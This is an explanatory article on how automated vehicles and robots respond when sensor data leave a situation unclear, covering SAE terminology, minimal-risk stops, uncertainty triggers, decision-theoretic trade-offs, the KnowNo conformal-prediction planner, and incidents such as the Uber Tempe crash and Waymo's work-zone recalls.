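# Asking, handing back control or stopping: what automated vehicles and robots do when their sensors leave the situation unclear

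## What a machine can do when its sensors leave the situation open

Automated vehicles and robots sometimes do not get enough information from their sensors to choose an action. Suppose a driverless car comes to a junction where the traffic light looks dark. The power may be out across the district, as it was across a large part of San Francisco in December 2025. Drivers on every side then face dark lights too, and in many American states the law requires them to stop and take turns. But low sun may be hiding a working lamp, or this one signal may have failed while the cross street still has a green light, and drivers there have no reason to slow down. The camera image can look the same in each case. Taking its turn is correct in a power cut, but if the cross street has a green light, the car will drive into the path of traffic.

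Sensor data are *underdetermined* when they fit two or more situations that call for different actions. Sensor data are never complete, but most gaps make no difference to the driving. For example, a car passes a shape on the verge in the same way whether it is a bush or a litter bin. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from which engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary, contains an example where the gap does matter. A vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, but the object is an empty bag.

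### Three kinds of uncertainty

To decide what to do, a machine may need more information about its surroundings (is the power out?), what the user wants, or its own condition (is the lamp dark, or has the camera failed?). The software may register all three kinds of uncertainty in much the same way, as inconclusive data, but they need different remedies.

Uncertainty about what a person wants is easiest to see in a household robot. If someone tells it to fetch the cup and there are two cups on the table, the robot has to ask which one the person wants. Its cameras already show both cups clearly, so a better sensor would not help.

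Such questions have fewer uses on the road. SAE International divides driving into strategic decisions (whether, when and where to go), tactical ones (when to change lane, how fast to drive) and operational ones (split-second corrections of steering and brakes). It treats the strategic decisions as the user's business, even where navigation software does some of the work. A robotaxi can therefore sensibly ask its passenger whether to stop before or after the junction. But asking about intent can resolve only uncertainty about intent. If the traffic signal is dark, a passenger who answers "go on" gives the vehicle no information about the traffic, such as whether the cross street has a green light.

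Questions of fact differ from questions of intent, though the two are easy to confuse because a person answers both with an instruction. In the example of the empty bag, a remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises the bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. This works because the person interprets the image better than the software does. It would presumably not work if the cameras were at fault, since the worker would see the same bad image.

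A person inside the car may be better placed to judge the machine's condition. SAE International expects someone in the driver's seat of certain automated cars to notice a burst tyre from the way the car pulls to one side, even if the system gives no alert. It does not expect that person to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, because this doesn't affect the automated driving.

The kinds of uncertainty can also overlap. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a hypothetical vehicle that hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so its driving system can no longer detect whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear. The shoulder may be empty. The uncertainty about the road comes entirely from the damage to the vehicle, so asking the passenger where to stop will not resolve it.

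### Asking, handing over, stopping

A machine whose sensors leave the situation unclear can respond in three ways. It can ask a person a question and use the answer while keeping control itself, which is called a *clarification request*. It can hand control to a person. Or it can perform a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, which for a road vehicle nearly always ends in a stop.

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat would typically handle the dark traffic light in roughly this way. It stops at the line, as it would for a red light. Its software compares the image with the map, which shows a signal here, and with the behaviour of the cross traffic. If that is not enough, the car sends a question and live video to a support centre, where a worker looks at the junction and replies that the power is out. The car then waits its turn and drives across, with the software doing all the steering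 and braking. If no answer comes in time, or the worker cannot tell either, the car pulls over to the kerb if it can, turns on its hazard lights and waits for someone to get it moving again.

The middle stage is different in a private car with a person in the driver's seat. The system asks the person to take over, keeps driving for some seconds, and stops only if nobody responds. Asking, handing over and stopping are therefore more a set of options than a fixed sequence, and many vehicles have only some of them.

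The robotaxi at the line has also been blocking a live traffic lane since it sent its question. The driver behind can't tell whether it is waiting for an answer or has stopped trying to proceed. How much asking disrupts traffic therefore depends heavily on how long the answer takes.

### The terms

The standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a taxonomy first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The April 2021 edition, published with the International Organization for Standardization, clarified the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). It still appears to be the current edition. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) treated J3016 as today's prevalent taxonomy but argued for revising it, partly because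 a single scale of levels mixes up what the system can do with what the human has to do.

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while engaged: steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as types of road, weather, speeds and hours of the day. The limits of an ODD can be unclear. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where the paint is worn. For a short distance, the system can use its map or follow the car ahead. If the lines are missing for longer, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.

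At *Level 3* the ADS drives within its ODD, and a person must take over when asked. This person does not have to watch the road. SAE International requires only that they be receptive, as people notice a ringing telephone without listening for it. The United Nations vehicle rules call the request a *transition demand*, and SAE International's nearest term is "request to intervene". After making the request, the ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds.

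At *Level 4* the system must be able to reach a stable stop without anyone's help. Everyone in the car is a passenger and may be asleep. The car may still prompt a passenger to drive, for example where the motorway ends, but its safety does not depend on the passenger responding. Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves where there is a clear shoulder. They remain Level 3 because they cannot do so everywhere in their operational design domain (ODD).

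The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's level based on what the design is meant to do, and no test establishes it. SAE International stresses that its taxonomy describes systems and imposes no requirements on them. As a result, someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the person expected to take over. "Level 4" on a data sheet is the manufacturer's claim that the car can always bring itself to a stop, and an assessor still needs evidence for that claim.

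A *fallback*, in the broad sense, is what a system does when it cannot or should not continue its normal operation. SAE International uses the word more narrowly, for the response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably or to an exit from the ODD. A dark traffic light may be neither if a robotaxi meets it on a clear day, in the middle of its service area, with a working camera. Input can be underdetermined even when every component works and every design condition is met, so a designer who plans only for failures and ODD exits will miss some cases.

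People can help remotely in two ways. In *remote assistance*, they give the ADS advice or answers, such as a new path around unannounced roadworks, and the ADS keeps driving. In *remote driving*, they steer and brake over a radio link and can overrule the ADS; SAE International does not count this as automation. Remote assistance is now a routine part of running driverless fleets, and AVSC (2026), an SAE-affiliated industry consortium, has issued a best practice for training and qualifying remote assistants.

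Both kinds of help need a connection, which can fail. In the preprint *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its ODD. It calls a remote operator, who guides it in among the cones, but halfway through the link degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS may be unable to stop it properly either, because it was not designed for these conditions. The vehicle might run into the road workers, or brake so hard that the car behind hits it. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the vehicle to an adequate stop without the link.

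A vehicle can safely rely on asking, remote driving or a transition demand only if it also has an acceptable way to stop, even though stopping comes last in the sequence of three responses. Otherwise it has no fallback when the answer does not come or the person in the driver's seat ignores the demand.

### What "minimal risk" promises

The *minimal-risk manoeuvre* (MRM) is the automated manoeuvre a vehicle uses to stop itself in such a case, and the *minimal-risk condition* (MRC) is the state it ends up in. SAE International defines the MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring the vehicle to, after performing the fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued".

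That definition uses the verb "reduce", which is weaker than the name suggests. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, includes earlier versions of the entry. The January 2020 version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June 2020 the entry described a stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and every version since has kept "reduce". The European consensus wording in *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from the EU-funded project FAME, also describes a stopped state that reduces the risk.

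Reduce it compared with what? The natural reading is: compared with carrying on. Write R(stop) for the risk of the stop and R(continue) for the risk of continuing the trip. The definitions then ask for

R(stop) < R(continue),

whereas a stop with an acceptable level of risk would have to satisfy

R(stop) ≤ T,

where T is the most risk that a regulator or the public will accept. The first inequality does not imply the second. If carrying on is dangerous enough, a fairly dangerous stop still counts as an improvement.

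A system can choose the least risky stop only from those it can still carry out, which depend on the vehicle and the place. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed town shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser rangefinder) might stop where it is. After the collision with the deer, the system cannot check the way to the shoulder, so its best remaining option may be to stop in a live lane. The damage has raised the lowest level of risk the system can reach. It is disputed whether such a stop, forced by the system's own limits, should count as a minimal-risk condition.

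Different terms can obscure similar outcomes. When a Level 3 car stops in its lane because nobody answered the transition demand, the driver behind meets a stationary car, just as if the car had stopped there to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International classes the unanswered-demand stop separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy" performed by the vehicle and not by the automated driving system (ADS).

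Brettin and colleagues write that a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) does not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level. They also distinguish a minimal-risk condition (MRC) from a *safe state*, which poses no unreasonable risk. The European Union's definition of the manoeuvre, which they quote, equates the two. Under that definition, the vehicle stops in "a safe condition", which is explained as minimal-risk conditions. Several of the same engineers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following vehicle's reaction time, and judged that on their assumptions the manoeuvre could count as unsafe. The result covers only one crude manoeuvre in one setting, but it shows that stopping does not by itself ensure safety.

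R also leaves out who is exposed. A car that stops at a dark junction protects its passengers, and anyone who might have been in front of it, from a wrong guess about the signal. But it exposes the driver behind, the cyclist who has to swing out around it, and perhaps a patient in an ambulance that cannot get through. Such a fallback may lower the total risk, or it may mostly change who bears it. Much depends on the *resolution time*, the time from the stop until the vehicle moves on or someone removes it, because the people around the car remain exposed throughout. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, raised concerns with developers about automated vehicles that impede first responders.

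## Noticing that the sensor data do not settle what to do

A car asks a question, hands over control or stops only after its software detects that it should not simply carry on. Engineers program this detection as a set of *triggers*, tests that run continuously while the system is driving and can start a fallback. If no trigger fires, the vehicle acts on the interpretation its software ranks highest, and nobody at the support centre learns that the situation was unclear.

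### The main triggers

The simplest trigger checks whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD). Position, time of day and speed are easy to check, because a map, a clock and a speedometer supply them. Weather and the state of the road are harder. The vehicle has to detect heavy rain with the same sensors that the rain is degrading. Roadworks are harder still, because software that doesn't recognise the cones cannot detect that the vehicle has entered a work zone unless someone has marked the closure on its map. Even at the dark traffic light, a vehicle can pass every ODD check.

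Sensor self-tests check for faults in the vehicle itself. The electronics can detect missing camera frames or an overheating lidar, and software can detect dirt on a lens by finding a patch of the image that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves. These tests catch the faults their designers thought of, but they are weaker on partial faults. They can also pass a working camera that is pointing into low sun, even though its picture of the signal lamp is useless.

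A vehicle with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. If the lidar detects a surface ahead and the radar detects nothing, the surface may be a cloud of steam. Comparison works when the sensors fail for different reasons, but heavy snow can degrade cameras and lidar together, and they may then agree on a wrong picture. Neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a lamp is lit, so some camera readings cannot be checked this way. Sensors also often disagree harmlessly, as when a radar picks up a strong echo from a metal drain cover that the camera shows lying flat in the road. Engineers therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, which means the vehicle may miss a real conflict.

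Software can interpret data from the same sensor inconsistently over time. If it labels an object a car, then a bicycle, then a car again, it is not classifying the object reliably. Counting such changes takes little computation and can serve as a trigger for asking, handing back control or stopping. The count requires the software to store its recent labels, and this is less routine than one might expect.

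Most of the research concerns the confidence of the neural networks that interpret the images. A network that classifies objects gives each class it knows a score, z, and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A trigger can fire when the largest probability falls below a threshold, or when the probabilities are too spread out. The usual measure of spread is the entropy,

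H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i.

A network that splits its probability equally between "lamp lit" and "lamp dark" has an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives 98% to one and 2% to the other, the entropy is about 0.14 bits.

The softmax formula makes the probabilities add up to 1 across the classes the network knows, so an object that belongs to none of them still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. They also found that correct answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, so the probability is informative even though it is not a reliable measure of the chance that an answer is right.

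One improvement is to train several networks separately and measure how far their answers differ. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this and other methods on increasingly corrupted images. The confidence estimates of all the methods got worse as the images became less like the training data, but those from groups of networks remained the most reliable overall. However, networks trained on the same data can share weaknesses and agree on a wrong answer.

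Even with better probabilities, these triggers would measure uncertainty about labels, whereas a fallback should depend on uncertainty about what to do. If a network gives equal probability to a bush and a litter bin on the verge, its entropy over those two labels is at its maximum, but the vehicle has no reason to slow down. At the junction, the network may correctly give a 99% probability that the lamp is dark, but that score does not show that the reason is unknown. A better trigger would work out the best action under every interpretation that is at all plausible and fire if the actions differ. This takes more computing and only helps if the true interpretation is among those considered.

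The last family of triggers scores how unfamiliar the input is. A common method takes the network's internal description of the image, a long list of numbers f(x), and measures its distance from the average μ of the training images, allowing for how much those images normally vary (the matrix Σ):

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

The alarm goes off when an input lies far from the training data in the network's feature space. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize this approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to tell known classes apart learns the features that help it do so, and it may map an entirely new object close to a familiar one because it never had to learn the difference. Confidence scores lead to the opposite error, since an ordinary but ambiguous image also gets a low score. I find the criticism persuasive for driving,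 because the dark traffic light is a familiar object in a familiar place.

Some newer methods use language models to look for scenes whose parts are ordinary but whose combination is odd. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights. Each object is familiar, but a car that obeys the lights will behave absurdly. Because large models are slow, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast check in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. It compares the scene with descriptions of normal experience, and a slower model is called to choose a fallback only if the check flags an anomaly. The planner keeps the fallback options open until the slower model has finished. This division of labour is sensible, but if the fast check misses an anomaly, the slower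 model is never called.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms if unclear scenes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 scene in 1,000 is unclear in a way that matters. A detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 scenes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unclear scenes | 99 | 1 | 100 |
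| Clear scenes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All scenes | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which is about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(unclear | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of an unclear scene from 0.1% to 9%. Whether 9% is high enough to justify a reaction depends on the reaction. Easing off the accelerator and checking the scene again causes little disruption, but stopping in a live lane eleven times for every real problem would make the car a hazard. If the car assesses a new scene every ten seconds, it makes 360 assessments and raises about four alarms an hour.

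For half of the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing any more unclear scenes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the system miss more unclear scenes. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds, can make this trade-off explicit but does not remove it.

Another way to cut false alarms is to wait and check again. If two successive checks were independent, requiring both to fire would reduce false alarms to 0.01% and still catch 98% of the unclear scenes, and about 91% of the alarms would then be real. But successive checks are rarely independent. A shadow that causes an error now will probably cause the same error half a second later, so the true gain is smaller. The car also keeps moving while it waits, covering almost 20 metres every second at 44 mph.

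The 99% in this example is also the hardest number for a designer to measure. Engineers can count false alarms by reviewing the alarms, but to count misses they have to find the unclear scenes that triggered no alarm, and those look like normal driving in the logs until something goes wrong. Test sets help only to the extent that someone thought to include the right scenes.

### The crash in Tempe

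On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The way Uber's engineers had dealt with the software's false alarms contributed to her death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the software's behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

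The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds it classified her as a bicycle, then as "other", then as a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to handle pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

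The repeated changes of label were strong evidence that the software could not reliably identify what was ahead. A trigger based on disagreement between labels over time would have had several seconds to fire, but the system had no such trigger, and it ignored earlier labels whenever it assigned a new one.

The software registered that a collision was likely 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, which the company called *action suppression*. Its developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they gave the system time to verify the hazard or find another path, and the operator time to take over. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. It hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

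A rough calculation shows how much the second mattered. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it registered the hazard, with no delay in the brakes, it would have been travelling at about 18 mph when it reached her. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher. The crash might still have happened, but it would have been much less severe.

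Uber relied on the operator to cover for all this. She was looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators were among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. The alert came too late to help even an attentive operator. Uber removed the action suppression after the crash.

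The Tempe case is old and involved an experimental system, so it is poor evidence about what current software can perceive. It is still the best-documented example of a trigger that its designers deliberately delayed, largely because investigators obtained and published the logs.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Forgetting an earlier observation caused another collision on 8 May 2026, this one involving a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, and had come to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which relates the company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then came between the car and the officer. When the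 junction looked clear, the car entered it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

When no officer is visible at a junction, the officer may have finished and left, in which case the car can go, or may be standing behind a lorry, in which case it must wait. The car cannot tell which from the current image alone, so it has to use what it sensed in the previous few seconds. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports from the filing that Waymo found its software did not fully retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. The company identified no other collision of this kind.

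A low-confidence trigger would probably not have helped here, because the software had recognised the signal correctly and the junction looked empty. The remedy is to keep the instruction in force until there is evidence that it has ended, such as a new signal or a clear view of the place where the officer stood. However, a car that keeps waiting after the officer has left will block the junction.

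Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, along with another about closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In this industry, a recall usually means a software update that doesn't require bringing the cars in.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Before the freeway recall, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned roadworks on 11 and 19 April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. It described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and explained that the cars could enter work zones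 and drive through them at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone.

That "and/or" covers two different faults. The software may not have recognised the work zone, in which case nothing could have triggered a response. Or it may have recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher, such as a merging car. In that case the decision was wrong, and a better detector would not have helped. Waymo has not published how many of the thirteen cars had each fault.

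It is also not public whether any of the cars registered uncertainty or requested help. Waymo addresses neither point in the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June or in the amended version of 2 July. According to the amended version, the new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in one. Waymo also made changes to enable more remote assistance after a car has entered a work zone. These changes suggest that the earlier response to uncertainty was inadequate, but they do not establish what happened in any particular car.

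Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a work zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car may have sped up because it had not recognised the zone or because it was trying to get clear of some other hazard, so his account doesn't settle the matter either.

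In another recall, Waymo did disclose that the software had detected a problem, but the software's response was too weak. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was possibly impassable.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The remedy did not prevent eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered active roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic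 on Interstate 280 so that workers could clear debris. Several officers had to block its path with their cars. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, but this does not show whether the car had contacted Waymo's own staff.

On 6 November, according to Tiền Phong, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents. The problem persisted through repeated attempts to fix it, but Waymo has not published freeway mileage alongside the incident counts, so it is unclear whether the problem became more or less frequent after the June remedy.

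On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. The DMV's published reasons cover what the cars did on the road but not whether they registered uncertainty. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

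The freeway recall of 19 November covers all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, and the California restriction had no end date. The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

Waymo's interim remedy is to keep its cars off freeways altogether. In effect, this replaces a trigger that depends on recognising cones and patrol cars with an ODD check that needs only a map. The check is far more reliable, but the cars can no longer use the many miles of freeway where nothing is closed.

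## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

When a trigger fires, the software can act on its best guess, ask someone, or stop. The choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how bad it would be to wait or stop at that spot. Decision theory combines these factors into an *expected loss*, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results.

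### Comparing expected losses

Let p be the probability that the machine's best guess is right, and L the loss if it acts on a wrong one. Asking takes time, which costs c, and there remains a chance e that the machine ends up with a wrong answer. Stopping costs S, which includes the delay and the risk to everyone around the stopped machine. The software should choose the smallest of these three amounts:

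- act: (1 − p)L
- ask: c + eL
- stop: S

In an example with invented numbers, the car at the dark traffic light assigns a 97% probability to a power cut. Acting on a wrong explanation would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting for an answer means a loss of 5, and the answer is wrong 1% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 if the car acts on its guess and 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15 if it asks. Asking halves the expected loss even though the guess is very probably right. Stopping is the best option on an empty road, where the loss is only 10, but the worst in a live lane, where it is 40.

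Rearranging the first two amounts shows that acting beats asking when

p > 1 − e − c/L,

which is 98.5% here. The threshold depends on L, so no single level of confidence is right for every decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the live lane gives:

| Loss from a wrong guess (L) | Act | Ask | Stop | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 40 | Act |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 40 | Ask |
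| 10,000 | 300 | 105 | 40 | Stop |

The car's confidence is the same in all three rows, but it should go ahead when a mistake would only scrape a wheel and stop, even in a live lane, when a mistake could kill someone.

If low sun has washed out the camera image, a remote worker looking at the same image may also be wrong 3% of the time. Asking then costs 35, which is more than acting. The cost c also rises with every second of waiting, and once it passes 20, asking costs more than acting. If no answer comes in 10% of cases and the car then has to stop, asking in the live lane costs 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 18.

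The inputs to this calculation are hard to obtain. If the network is overconfident and the true p is 90%, the expected loss from acting is 100, not 30. To set L and S, a designer has to weigh a rare death against a common delay, often for different people. Robotics researchers have mostly let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead, and a statistical procedure then uses test cases to work out when the robot has to ask.

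### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The best-known planner of this kind is KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It uses *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a model's unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. The robot chooses each action in four steps:

1. A language model receives a text description of the scene, the person's instruction and some worked examples. It writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
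2. The software labels the options A to E and asks the language model which is correct. The probability that the model gives to each letter is that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias in scoring whole sentences, where the probability depends heavily on the length.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff. These options form the *prediction set*.
4. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds more than one, the robot asks the person to choose among them.

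In Ren and colleagues' example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. Suppose the model gives invented scores of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to the other three options together. With a cutoff of 0.20, both bowls are in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might score 0.93 and be the only one in the set, and the robot would act without asking.

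The cutoff comes from a *calibration* done in advance. Engineers collect N scenarios like those the robot will meet, mark the right action in each, and run the model on them. For each scenario they calculate

κ = 1 − (the model's score for the right action),

so κ is large when the model gave the right action a low score. They sort these numbers from small to large and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This number is called q̂, and the cutoff is 1 − q̂.

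With 99 scenarios and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest κ is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.20, as in the bowl example. A weaker language model would give the right actions lower scores, so the 90th smallest κ might be 0.95. The cutoff would then fall to 0.05 and more options would pass, so the robot would compensate for the weaker model by asking more often.

This works because, if the new scenario and the 99 earlier ones come independently from the same source, the new κ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, and in exactly those cases the right action passes the cutoff. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The argument does not require the model's scores to be accurate.

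In a task with several steps, the scenarios are not independent, because each action changes what the robot meets next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They take the model's lowest score for a correct action anywhere in the sequence, and the resulting cutoff covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal statement is

P(right action is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε.

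To turn this into a guarantee about task completion, Ren and colleagues need further assumptions. The person must answer correctly by picking the right action if the robot offers it, supplying it if the right choice is "not listed", and halting the robot if the right choice is missing from the set. The text description must match the scene, and the robot's arm must be able to carry out the action. Most importantly, new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so a cutoff calibrated in one kitchen carries no guarantee for a workshop.

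Even when every assumption holds, the 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new scenarios. An engineer who draws an unrepresentative set of 99 scenarios gets a different rate, usually between 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter setting so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets one could draw.

The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose common situations make up 90% of a robot's work. If the robot is right in 95% of those and 45% of the rest, it still reaches 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions, since a robot can meet it by always asking.

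Conformal prediction also counts every error alike, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or starts a fire, so designers have to account for the losses when they choose ε. With an error rate of 10% and a loss of 1,000 per error, the expected loss could reach 100 per decision, more than the expected loss of any of the three options at the dark traffic light.

A much smaller ε needs many more scenarios. With N scenarios, the lowest usable error rate is 1/(N + 1), which is 1% for 99 scenarios. Below that, the formula calls for the 100th smallest of 99 numbers, which does not exist, so every option stays in the set and the robot always asks. An error rate of one in a million takes about a million labelled scenarios. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step scenarios in about an hour and a half, and at that pace a million would take about 3,750 hours. A large company could do that much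 labelling, but it would find it much harder to make the scenarios resemble what its vehicles will encounter.

### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in a simulation where a robot arm received unclear instructions about coloured blocks and bowls, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closer to the target than the alternatives they tried, but how often it asked varied widely with the type of unclear wording. It asked in 18% of cases when the instructions used unusual names for objects ("the receptacle"), 69% when positions were vague ("next to the bowl") and 79% when numbers were vague ("a few blocks").

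They then used real robots to compare KnowNo with Simple Set, an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a chosen level. To make the comparison fair, they tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
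| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo asked less than Simple Set for the same result. In the kitchen, its plans met the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of tasks because of physical errors, such as failed grasps, which the calibration does not include. The robot also depended heavily on people, asking at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home.

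### Questions in the wrong places

A robot can meet its target success rate and still ask in the wrong cases. To test for this, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. One task in each pair is clear and the other is ambiguous. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one.

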